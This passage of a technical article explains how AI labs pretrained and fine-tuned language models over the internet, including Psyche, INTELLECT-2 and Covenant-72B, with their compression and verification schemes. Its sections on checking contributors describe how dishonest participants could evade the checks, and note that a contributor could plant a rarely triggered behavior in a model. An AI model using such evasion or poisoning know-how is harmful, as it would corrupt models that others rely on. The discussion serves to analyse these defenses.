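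The other change overlaps communication with training. In Nous Research's schedule, the nodes generate an update in step 0, exchange and check it during step 1, and apply it in step 2. The nodes avoid waiting only if each transfer takes less time than a training step.

Whether it does depends on the number of nodes. Suppose INTELLECT-1 had used this method, with k = 32 and 13 bits per entry. For its 10 billion parameters, each node would have produced

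10 billion × 32/4,096 × 13 bits ≈ 1.0 gigabit,

or about 127 MB per step. A 500 Mb/s link carries that in two seconds, and a step took about 23. But with 14 nodes, each one would have had to receive 13 such messages, or 1.65 GB, which takes 26 seconds over the same link. INTELLECT-1's ring moved 18.6 GB per node every 100 steps, an average of only 186 MB per step. At these settings, then, compressing every step would have moved about nine times as much data as synchronizing rarely. Psyche may well use a smaller k, and faster links would hide the transfer completely. The calculation does show that a large compression factor for sent data says little about the load on a network with many nodes. Somebody also has to upload every copy that a node downloads, so the average upload grows too.

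Nous Research expects the problem to ease as models get larger, because DisTrO's messages grow more slowly than the model. With a fixed chunk size and a fixed k, the messages would grow in proportion to the model, so slower growth means sending a smaller share of a larger model's components. Experiments would have to determine how small that share can be without harming the model.

### The 15B test run

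The first public test of DisTrO took place in late 2024, when Nous Research pretrained a 15-billion-parameter model and broadcast its progress on a website. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* reported in early December that the run was more than 75% complete, with about 57 hours to go. At a steady pace, the whole run would have taken at least nine days. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the hardware, which included H100s at several sites in the United States and Europe. The run tested the links between sites using professional data-center equipment, not volunteers' machines.

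Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* later summarized the run's reliability results. The run went through more than 11,000 steps, training sped up as data centers added nodes partway through, and individual node failures had no effect on it. The announcement also credits DisTrO with "the fastest convergence rate of any distributed training system", but does not compare it with another system or with a centrally trained 15B model.

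The published evidence that DisTrO can match centralized training came from smaller models. In an August 2024 test, Nous Research replaced AdamW with a DisTrO version, kept the other settings the same, trained on 105 billion tokens and found that the loss matched AdamW's. The data exchanged per step fell from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB, which VentureBeat reports as an 857-fold reduction. The Psyche announcement gives a range of 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, while *DeMo* measured at most 85-fold. These figures come from different versions of the method and different ways of counting, and the largest has the least published evidence.

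By the end of 2024, Nous Research had shown that a 15B model could keep training over the internet and that small models lost little or nothing from the compression, but it had not shown both in the same run. It first published a side-by-side test on a full-sized model about a year later, with Hermes 4.3, and that test covered post-training rather than pretraining.

### How Psyche organizes a run

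Prime Intellect dealt with unreliable nodes by giving more authority to a central process. Psyche also needs a central authority, but Nous Research put it on Solana, a public blockchain, which is a shared record maintained by many independent computers. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that anyone can inspect. It keeps the list of participants, controls when the run changes phase, and supplies the random numbers used to assign data and duties. The model and its updates are far too large for a blockchain, so the participating machines, called clients, send them directly to each other.

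A run consists of epochs of, say, 500 training steps each. (In most writing on machine learning an epoch is one pass through the training data, which is something else.) Each epoch goes through the same phases:

1. The coordinator waits until enough clients have connected.
2. The clients download the current model, either from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, or layer by layer from clients that already have it. If too many disconnect, the coordinator returns to waiting.
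3. Training begins. For each step the coordinator publishes a random seed, from which every client can work out which data it has to process. The clients compute their updates and share them.
4. A few clients, chosen at random, act as witnesses. They report to the coordinator which results they have received, and the next step starts.
5. At the end of the epoch, some clients save a copy of the model, and newcomers can join. The coordinator ends an epoch early if too few clients remain or too few witnesses report.

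Owners can withdraw their machines between epochs without disrupting other participants. Psyche pauses to admit new nodes as a group, while INTELLECT-1 paused for each one.

Some machines will still drop out in the middle of an epoch. INTELLECT-1 used heartbeats to detect this, while Psyche uses reports from other clients. A client that receives nothing from another client reports this to the coordinator, which removes the silent client after enough such reports. The remaining clients later train on the data it left unprocessed.

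The witnesses' reports have to be small because they go onto the blockchain. Each report is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To record a result, the witness runs several hash functions on it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Anyone can later check for a particular result by repeating the calculation. If any of its bits is 0, the witness never recorded it. If all of them are 1, the witness almost certainly did, although other results may by chance have set the same bits. Nous Research accepts these occasional errors because the reports are much shorter.

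Psyche also avoids the virtual private network that slowed INTELLECT-1. It uses Iroh, a networking system in which each client's address is a permanent cryptographic key, wherever the client is on the internet. To connect directly, two clients behind firewalls try to reach each other at the same moment, which briefly opens a path through both firewalls. According to Nous Research, this works about 90% of the time, and relay servers handle the remaining connections.

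The blockchain decentralizes the running of the schedule, taking it out of Nous Research's hands, and leaves a public record. But for the first phase the company planned to screen all hardware providers itself, and its control over who may take part makes a schedule that no one can censor matter less.

### Checking that clients did the training

A witness can confirm that a client's result arrived, but can't tell from a Bloom filter whether the client trained properly or sent plausible nonsense. Checking that requires repeating the work. Nous Research has a theoretical model of a way to do this, but no practical implementation.

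GPUs already differ in how they round, and DisTrO adds another source of variation. The components a node sends depend on its own copy of the model, and these copies differ slightly because the nodes never average their full, uncompressed data. A tiny difference may decide whether a component makes the top k. Results from honest nodes will therefore overlap but not be identical.

Nous Research proposes three measures of similarity, any one of which an attacker could fool on its own. The Jaccard index is the share of elements that two results have in common, but it ignores their order, so a shuffled result can pass. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences in value, and the company worries that an attacker could arrange changes that cancel out. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the results differ, but some shuffled results change few positions. An attacker would find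 it harder to fool all three at once, though it is unclear how much harder. The Manhattan and Hamming distances nearly coincide when the nodes send only signs, because two entries can then differ by no more than 2.

None of these measures stops an attacker who stays within the limits, and Nous Research acknowledges that only experiments could show how far such small, steady changes would shift a model. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, a post by LambdaClass, the software company that helped build Psyche, also describes the measures as still being explored. Until that work is done, Psyche relies mainly on screening providers for protection.

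### Consilience: the plan

Nous Research announced Consilience, Psyche's first run, in May 2025 as the largest pretraining run ever conducted over the internet. The model was to have 40 billion parameters, four times as many as INTELLECT-1, and to train on 20 times as many tokens. It used an attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) from DeepSeek-V3. Consilience was dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its parameters for each token.

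Nous Research chose the model's size so that one server with eight GPUs could train it and a single gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 3090, could run it. DeMo stores one momentum number per parameter where AdamW stores two, so at 32 bits each, the weights, gradients and momentum of a 40B model take about 480 GB, which fits in the 640 GB of eight H100s. The RTX 3090 has 24 GB, which is enough to hold the finished model only if each weight is compressed to about 4 bits.

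This limits how much ordinary people could help to train such models. The Psyche announcement lists gaming cards among the hardware it would bring together, and LambdaClass mentions gaming PCs, but Consilience would not have fit on any of them. In October 2025, a member of Nous Research's forum who was building a computer around a new gaming card asked about the chances of contributing meaningfully. For a 40B pretraining run, the chances would have been close to zero even without the whitelist.

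Nous Research planned to train on FineWeb (14 trillion tokens of web pages), FineWeb-2 (4 trillion tokens in other languages) and The Stack V2 (about 0.2 trillion tokens of computer code, repeated to make up 1 trillion), for a total of 19 trillion, roughly the advertised figure. The company avoided data chosen to raise benchmark scores. It also skipped annealing, the usual final stage of pretraining on selected data, because it wanted a base model that represented human writing broadly. It planned to follow this raw model with an annealed version.

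### How far Consilience got

The Psyche Foundation's download page lists the untrained starting weights, last updated on 30 April 2025, and three sets of trained weights, last updated on 15 May, 1 August and 14 August. In their comparison with Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues cite the 14 August set, which they say was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens.

If the run lasted from mid-May to mid-August, it processed about 13 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would have taken more than four years. The dates show only when files changed, so the true pace may have been higher for part of the time, but no plausible correction would make the original goal feasible on the hardware Nous Research had. Meeting that goal would have required several times as many nodes, and with DisTrO each additional node increases the data that all the others have to download.

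Nous Research did not give this as its reason for stopping. In its post on the next phase of Psyche, the company declares the test a success because it verified that training at this scale over the internet was possible, and says it is now moving "from provability to performance". The post does not mention any technical failure, the date training stopped, or the number of tokens. Nous still describes Consilience as the largest distributed pretraining run ever, both in parameters and in data. Consilience was larger than INTELLECT-1 on both measures, though only narrowly on data (1.2 trillion tokens to 1 trillion).

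The explanation is reasonable, since a company that wants to publish strong models has little reason to spend years finishing one whose design dates from early 2025. But stopping early meant that Consilience tested the method for only a small part of the planned training and did not reach the harder goal of producing a competitive base model over the internet.

### What Psyche trained afterwards

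Nous Research went back to smaller experiments to find a better mixture of training data for its next base model. By November 2025 the Psyche Foundation had posted six 4-billion-parameter models named after different combinations of web text, code, mathematics and PDF documents. Psyche could now train several models at once and supported supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning planned.

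For its next product, Hermes 4.3, Nous Research post-trained ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B instead of pretraining its own model. It trained Hermes 4.3 once on Psyche and once on a conventional cluster for comparison. The company reports that with 24 nodes, all communication finished during computation and added no training time, so the overlapped schedule evidently worked at that size.

It is unclear what Psyche has trained in 2026, and Hermes 4.3 remains its last well-documented large run. Nous Research itself has continued to release models. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (November 2026) presents a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous post-trained "to reinforce Western values". Like Hermes 4.3, Arete-27B builds on another company's pretraining, and its release is no evidence that training has begun on the successor to Consilience that those 4B experiments were preparing for.

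## Reinforcement learning with outside contributors: INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect launched in April 2025, used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba. Contributors' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and one trusted cluster trained on those answers. In INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, the nodes computed updates to the weights themselves. Having contributors supply text instead of gradients let Prime Intellect admit strangers, because text is much easier to check.

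### Why slow links matter less

Machines that generate rollouts don't have to exchange data with each other as they work, and they send back little data. A 10,000-token rollout, with the data for checking it, is roughly 0.1 MB, whereas INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged pseudo-gradients of 10 GB. A slow machine contributes fewer rollouts but doesn't hold up the others.

Most of the data goes from the training cluster to the contributors' machines (the workers), which need new weights after each round of training. Until the new weights arrive, the workers continue with the old ones. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that this delay does less harm than applying gradients late, as some pretraining methods do. A slightly outdated model can still solve a problem correctly, and the current model can learn from the solution.

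### Scoring answers in groups

INTELLECT-2 used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this run, and a program scores each one. In its simplest form, GRPO then calculates

advantage of an answer = its score − the group's average score.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A right answer's advantage shrinks as right answers become more common, so if 15 of the 16 were right, each right one would have an advantage of only about +0.06.

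If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups, and the workers kept generating answers until they had filled a batch with useful groups. Contributors' machines did this extra work rather than the training cluster, and the run could use more of those machines. The team also removed unsuitable problems in advance, based on how often a smaller model solved them in eight attempts. In an earlier test with a 7B model, rewards hardly rose without such a filter.

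The training set had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. A program that passed only some of its tests scored 0, so that the model could not earn credit by memorizing test cases. The team also wanted users to be able to choose how long the model thinks. Each prompt therefore specified a target length, and the score included a penalty for missing it:

total score = task score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

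A correct answer that was about 3,300 tokens too long or too short earned nothing.

### One cycle of the run

Prime Intellect ran two main experiments over two weeks. One used target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the other, the main run, used 2,000 to 10,000.

Each cycle began when the cluster finished training on a batch and published new weights, a 62 GB file. Prime Intellect's SHARDCAST software split the file into pieces and sent them to relay servers, and workers could start downloading from the relays before the whole file had arrived there. The broadcast to all nodes took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mb/s.

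Each worker picked relays at random, favoring those with a good recent record of speed and successful downloads, because the fastest relay would have been overloaded if every worker had used it. The worker then compared a checksum of the assembled file with the one the cluster had published. If they differed, it discarded the file and waited for the next version, since a second download would probably have finished too late. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers pass the weights to each other but decided against it, partly because this would have revealed contributors' IP addresses to strangers.

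The workers then checked a central counter to see which batch still needed rollouts and started generating them. In the short-answer experiment, the first file of rollouts arrived about 10 minutes after the broadcast ended, and checking usually took less than a minute. A full batch had 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. It was ready 22 minutes after the broadcast in the short-answer experiment and 29 minutes after in the main run. The cluster split the batch into eight parts and updated the weights after each. Together, the eight updates took about 22 minutes in the short-answer experiment and 21 in the main run.

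These timings made it hard to take part over a slow home connection. To download each version before the next one appeared, a worker needed nearly 400 Mb/s. At 100 Mb/s, the download would have taken 83 minutes, and by then the cluster would have been about four versions ahead. The relays kept only the last five versions, and the system typically rejected rollouts generated with outdated versions.

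### Training on answers from older weights

The timings also explain why the cluster could not wait for answers from the newest weights:

| Minutes | Short-answer experiment | Main run |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting new weights | 14 | 14 |
| Filling a batch after the broadcast | 22 | 29 |
| Total delay | 36 | 43 |
| Training on one batch | 22 | 21 |
| Training on two batches | 44 | 42 |

If the cluster had waited each time for answers generated with the newest weights, it would have been idle for 36 of every 58 minutes in the short-answer experiment, or 62% of the time. Prime Intellect instead used two-step asynchrony, in which the cluster trains on answers generated with weights two batches old. The cluster could then train on two batches while the next was being prepared. In the short-answer experiment, training on two batches took 44 minutes, longer than the 36-minute delay, so the next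 batch was ready in time. In the main run, the two times were almost equal. Using weights only one batch old would not have covered the delay in either experiment. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the training GPUs were hardly ever idle.

Before the run, the team tested whether using answers generated by older weights would harm training. It repeated DeepScaleR, an earlier reinforcement learning project that had trained a 1.5B model synchronously, at several levels of asynchrony. Even when the answers came from weights four steps old, rewards rose along the same curve as in the synchronous version. In the launch post, Jaghouar and colleagues say they reproduced DeepScaleR "without model degradation".

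The test is encouraging, but it used a model about a twentieth the size of QwQ-32B and a context of only 2,048 tokens. Nobody ran the 32B model synchronously for comparison. Jaghouar and colleagues call for more research on delays longer than two steps, though they expect that four or five steps would hide nearly every kind of waiting.

### Checking rollouts from strangers

A dishonest contributor could save money by using a smaller model, cutting answers short or compressing the weights. Prime Intellect's main defense was the method described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). It relies on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. A different model or prompt produces different activations, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the computation.

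Storing all of them would take too much space. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the *TOPLOC* tests, has 4,096 activations per token in its last hidden layer. A worker therefore makes a short record, called a commitment, after every 32 tokens:

1. It finds the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and notes their positions.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, using whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.
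3. It submits the polynomial's 128 coefficients and one further number needed to decode them, 258 bytes in total. The activations for those 32 tokens would have taken 262 KB.

A trusted validator runs the same text through the correct model, finds the 128 largest activations, and compares them with the values from the worker's polynomial. The values don't have to match exactly, because different GPUs round differently. TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least.

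The validator can check an answer up to 100 times faster than the worker wrote it. The worker's model writes one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each one, but the validator has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. It also checks only a random sample of the files, and contributors don't know which ones it will pick, so they have a reason to be honest with all of them. Making the commitments slowed the workers by about 1%.

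In the *TOPLOC* tests, a validator rejected an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differed in their exponents, which give a number's rough size. There were also limits on smaller differences. Honest answers had at most 28 exponent mismatches, even across different GPU types and software, while altered prompts produced at least 67 and different models at least 125. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the limits after looking at errors from these same experiments, so the wide gap between honest and dishonest answers is better evidence than the perfect score.

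TOPLOC is weaker against subtler cheating. Jaghouar and colleagues write that it reliably detects compressed models, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation. They suspect that a validator could reliably tell the two apart only if it used the same hardware setup as the worker. TOPLOC also can't detect a worker that has a small model write the answer and then runs the finished text through the large model to get the right activations.

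INTELLECT-2 had an additional check for this last trick. The validator looked at how likely the large model considered each token in the answer. If a small model had written it, the large model would find an unusual number of the tokens very unlikely. Other checks dealt with simpler forms of cheating. An answer had to continue to the maximum length or end where the model gave at least a 10% probability to stopping. Workers could not pick easy problems, because a formula assigned the problems:

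seed = node address × step + number of files already submitted for this step.

The seed determined the random selection, so the validator could repeat it. The system rejected any file that failed a check, penalized the node and removed it from the run.

The scores seem to have had less protection. Workers scored their own answers, running the model's programs on their own machines. The validators checked that the reported scores were within the permitted range, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe any check that rescored the answers. A worker that wrote honest rollouts but marked wrong answers as correct would apparently have passed. Jaghouar and colleagues also don't report how many files failed or how many nodes the system removed, so it is hard to know how much cheating workers attempted.

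### Keeping the training stable

The team's larger models tended to collapse during reinforcement learning. One cause was a gap in GRPO's formula. Let A be the advantage of an answer and r the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability at the start of the training step. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

With ε = 0.2, the clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. For a good answer (positive A), raising r above 1.2 brings no further gain, which prevents the model from changing too much at once. But for a bad answer (negative A), the minimum is the more negative value, which has no lower limit. If A = −0.25 and r = 100, the token contributes −25, 100 times its contribution at r = 1. A few such tokens could cause a huge, damaging update.

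Two-sided clipping adds an upper limit, δ, for this case:

min( min(r, δ) × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

INTELLECT-2 used δ = 4, so the same token would contribute only −1. Once r exceeds 4, the token no longer affects the update. The limit is well above 1.2 so that the model can still move away from bad answers quickly. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the limit made training much more stable, and note that the Chinese company MiniMax found the same at about that time.

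Gradients also grew steadily during training, more so in larger models, and the team had to severely limit the gradients' size. In the preliminary experiments, the randomness of the models' choices fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and every model collapsed soon afterwards. Stronger penalties for moving away from the original model delayed the collapse but also slowed learning. The team also switched off torch.compile, a standard tool for speeding up the code, because it caused collapses too.

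QwQ-32B was less stable than another 32B model built on the same pretrained model. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect this was because QwQ had already been through reinforcement learning. None of these problems has an obvious connection to the internet links, and a centralized run on QwQ might well have had them too.

### A small improvement over QwQ-32B

INTELLECT-2 earned clearly higher rewards on its training problems as the run went on. On standard benchmarks, it differed little from the model it started from:

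| Benchmark | What it tests | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one more problem solved. The loss on IFEval is about as large as the gains in mathematics and programming. On the model's download page, Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the loss to training only on mathematics and code.

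The model also didn't learn to control the length of its thinking. The length penalties fell much more slowly than in tests with smaller models, and the run ended before they leveled off. Users who ask for 2,000 tokens of thinking get similar results to those who ask for 10,000.

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) gives the same explanation for the small gains as the technical report: QwQ-32B had already had so much reinforcement learning that further general improvement was difficult. The company expected larger gains from a better starting model, such as the newer Qwen3, or from better training problems. This is plausible, but without a centralized run on the same problems, nobody can tell whether decentralization also reduced quality. Although the run is good evidence that the system worked, the small gains make it weak evidence that the system can make a strong model much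 stronger.

### How decentralized the run was

Most of INTELLECT-2's computing was decentralized. Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio of rollout computing to training computing as 4.5 in one place and about 4 in another, so the workers did roughly 80% of the total. It is unclear exactly what they counted. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so at a ratio of 4 the workers would have generated about 12 tokens for every one the cluster trained on. The discarded groups may explain this surplus of tokens. The ratio may also be based on the chips' theoretical speeds, which are far higher than their actual speeds when generating text.

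Control was much more centralized. A single cluster did all the training. A blockchain-style ledger recorded who had contributed, but a central program invited new nodes and gave them tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that the failure of any one of these central services could stop the run, and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system. Prime Intellect also hoped to distribute the training itself by training several models separately and merging them with DiLoCo.

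Joining was far easier than in the pretraining runs. A machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough, according to the launch post. Their combined 96 GB of memory could hold the 62 GB of weights with some working space left over. New workers had to download only the weights, and the others could keep working in the meantime, whereas INTELLECT-1's nodes had to pause while a new node downloaded what it needed. The launch post also proposed giving weaker machines problems with shorter target lengths so that they would finish at about the same time as stronger ones.

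Epoch AI mentions more than 800 nodes in the run, while the technical report names only 18 contributors. Both can be right, because one contributor can register many machines, and the higher figure may include machines that took part at different times. Two of the 18 names appear to be the online handles of Jaghouar and Ong, who worked on the run, which would leave at most 16 outsiders, some of them organizations. If the list is nearly complete, a small group supplied most of the computing power, even though anyone could join.

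### Prime Intellect since INTELLECT-2

In June and July 2025, Prime Intellect ran another collaborative project, SYNTHETIC-2, in which contributors' machines produced four million reasoning traces. Contributors could split a model between several machines to generate this training data, but they did not train a model.

The company trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, centrally, over two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs with a fast InfiniBand network (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME24, compared with 84.6 for Z.ai's own finished version of the model, and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 61.5. These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's. That is consistent with the explanation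 that QwQ-32B had little room to improve, but too much else changed between the two runs to confirm it.

INTELLECT-3 still used separate nodes for writing answers and for training, 44 and 16 respectively. It also relied on old weights more than INTELLECT-2 had. When new weights were ready, the writing nodes loaded them in the middle of an answer and carried on, so several versions of the model could contribute to one answer. The system discarded an answer only if more than eight versions had contributed. Without these mid-answer updates, each step took more than twice as long, so asynchronous training was useful inside a data center too.

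INTELLECT-3 also needed a correction that INTELLECT-2 lacked. INTELLECT-2's trainer calculated r from its own weights at the start of a step, even though older weights had generated the answers. INTELLECT-3's trainer compared its probabilities with those of the model that generated the answer, and left out tokens for which the two differed too much. Senghaas and colleagues found that the software generating answers and the software training the model could give noticeably different probabilities even with identical weights, a mismatch that could crash a run after several days.

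Epoch AI believes that INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralized reinforcement learning runs, but Prime Intellect has shown little sign of planning one. Senghaas and colleagues describe future work on AI agents, longer tasks and more training problems. Prime Intellect's list of posts up to June 2026 includes no decentralized training run after INTELLECT-2. The company's main announcements are about a library of reinforcement learning tasks, a platform where customers train their own models, and a partnership with Nvidia on open models.

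This business has grown quickly. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reported in July that the company had raised $130 million and had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* puts the company's value in July at $1 billion and calls it a "neocloud", a term for newer companies that rent out AI computing. Prime Intellect bought that startup, Moondream, largely for its technology for running models faster, according to Bishop's *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle* (2026). Thomas, Müller and Karten's *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Prime Agent, was downloaded more than 300,000 times between its launch in August and early October.

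## Admitting anyone, and splitting the model: Covenant-72B and Pluralis

While Prime Intellect moved its training back into a data center, Covenant AI and Pluralis Research continued to pretrain models over the internet, and each removed one restriction of the earlier runs. Covenant AI let anyone contribute to a 72-billion-parameter model without approval, though every contributor needed a server big enough for the whole model. Pluralis split an 8.6-billion-parameter model between machines so that contributors needed only one gaming GPU, but it screened the machines and ran the most critical ones itself.

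### SparseLoCo: rare and heavily compressed updates

Covenant AI started training Covenant-72B on 12 September 2025 and aimed for at least 1.2 trillion tokens. It reached about 1.1 trillion. Its optimizer, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo's rare synchronization with DeMo's idea of sending only the largest values. In the formulas below, θ stands for the shared weights, R for the number of contributing nodes, and eᵣ for a buffer in which node r stores what it hasn't sent. One round goes as follows:

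1. Each node takes 30 inner steps with AdamW, ends up with weights θᵣ, and computes its pseudo-gradient: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
2. It adds the buffer, keeps the k largest values and rounds them: sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ)).
3. It stores the rest for later rounds: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ.
4. Every node collects the others' messages, averages them and updates its copy of the model: θ ← θ − α(1/R) Σᵣ sᵣ.

Covenant AI set β to 0.95 and α to 1. Each node processed about 12 million tokens per round, a ninth of what INTELLECT-1's nodes processed between synchronizations, so Covenant AI's copies of the model had less time to diverge.

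Step 3 is error feedback, which DeMo also uses. Suppose a value has to exceed 1 to be among the largest, and training moves one weight by 0.1 per round, always in the same direction. The accumulated movement passes 1 in the 14th round, and the node sends it. But because β is below 1, a steady movement of 0.1 can accumulate to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, so a steady movement smaller than 0.05 would never be sent. Lidin and colleagues' claim that error feedback allows aggressive compression "without information loss" is therefore slightly too strong.

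Unlike INTELLECT-1's optimizer, SparseLoCo has no separate outer momentum. The buffer takes its place, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method. When a node sends very few values, nearly everything stays in the buffer, so the buffer holds almost the same running sum of past pseudo-gradients as outer momentum would.

### What the 146-fold compression refers to

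The nodes divide each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 values, and send the 64 largest from each block. Each value takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12. A more complex code could cut each position to about 7.4 bits, but the encoding took too long to be worthwhile.

| What a node sends per block | Bits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 values at 32 bits | 131,072 | None |
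| 64 values at 32 bits, with positions | 2,816 | 47-fold |
| 64 values at 2 bits, with positions | 896 | 146-fold |

Lidin and colleagues report that compression reduces communication more than 146-fold relative to "dense gradient communication", which, judging by the arithmetic, means a single exchange of all values at 32 bits. Synchronizing only every 30 steps reduces it another 30-fold. The total reduction relative to sending full gradients at every step is 146 × 30, or about 4,400-fold, which is the figure comparable to INTELLECT-1's 400-fold.

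The compression applies only to what a node sends, which is about 2 GB per round for the 72B model instead of 288 GB for the full pseudo-gradient. As with DeMo, each node has to download a separate message from every other contributor, or about 37 GB per round with 20 contributors. That is about 17 MB per training step per billion parameters, only slightly less than the 19 MB in INTELLECT-1. Compared with that run, SparseLoCo mainly made uploads smaller and let nodes synchronize three times as often.

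These volumes are hard to reconcile with the run's reported timings. Lidin and colleagues assume that each node downloads at no more than 500 Mb/s. At that speed, 37 GB would take about ten minutes, but they report an average of 70 seconds for all the communication in a round. The numbers would roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a node's eight GPUs.

Each contributor uploaded its update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there. Cloudflare could deliver the same file to many nodes quickly, so each contributor had to upload its update only once. This also avoided the problems INTELLECT-1 had with its ring, where one slow link held up everyone. However, it made the run depend on a single company's service.

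### Gauntlet: paying for updates that help

Since anyone could submit an update, Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to reject useless and malicious ones. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet's first use, in a smaller run where strangers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model and earned crypto tokens according to the value of their contributions.

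Gauntlet does not repeat a contributor's training, as Psyche's designers had proposed, but tests whether the update improves the model. A validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies one contributor's update, and measures the loss again:

score = loss before the update − loss after it.

This takes only forward passes, which need much less compute than training. The validator tests only some of the contributors in each round. Because a score from a small batch is noisy, the validator keeps a long-term ranking with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Quicker checks on every contributor test whether their node is online and has the current version of the model.

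A contributor could still copy someone else's update, which would lower the loss just as well. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor specific training data and measures how much their update lowers the loss on that data and on other text. An update should help most with the data it was computed from, so a contributor whose update helps more with other text gets a negative score. The system also rescales updates relative to their median size, so nobody can dominate the average by submitting a very large one.

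Gauntlet checks whether contributors' updates are useful, which isn't enough to show that the contributors are honest. A contributor could train properly and also plant a behavior that rarely appears in ordinary text, which would barely change the loss. Anyone could join the run, but the validator chose whose updates to include in the average.

### Who trained Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues counted 70 blockchain identities that had updates accepted during the run. They call this a lower bound on the number of contributors, since an identity can change hands. But one operator can also register several identities, so there could have been fewer independent participants. The run used updates from at most 20 contributors per round and 16.9 on average, while some others submitted updates in reserve to replace any that dropped out.

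A 72B model barely fits on the eight B200s that each contributor needed. At 32 bits per number, its weights, gradients and AdamW state take about 1.15 TB, and the error-feedback buffer adds 0.29 TB. The GPUs have roughly 1.5 TB of memory, which leaves little room for computation. The nodes therefore kept the buffer in CPU memory during the inner steps and swapped it with the AdamW state when preparing an update.

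People with such servers could easily earn money with them elsewhere, so payment mattered. Covenant-72B used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens for AI-related work and is divided into "subnets" for different projects. Lidin and colleagues attribute the steady participation partly to how they calibrated the rewards, which encouraged newcomers to join quickly when others left.

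Even so, fewer contributors took part than planned, and the team had to change the learning rate schedule during training. The schedule lowered the rate along a curve that ended at a fixed step. Each contributor processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so the main phase of 1.09 trillion tokens would have taken about 139,000 steps with 20 contributors. With an average of 16.9, it would take about 164,000, and the rate would have reached its minimum too early. Around step 80,000, the team held the rate constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. INTELLECT-1 had avoided this problem by using a constant rate from the start.

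When progress also stalled around step 110,000, the team reduced α, the size of the outer step, from 1 to 0.65, which helped. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark described the finished model as one "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024".

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

About a month after the report on Covenant-72B appeared, the model's developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor, the network that had paid the contributors. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced the departure on 9 April and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network alone. Officially, three people jointly approve its upgrades. Dare alleged that Steeves had stopped token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own community channels, shut down its subnet infrastructure, and sold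 large amounts of tokens to pressure the company. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reported that stopping the payments cut off the team's income.

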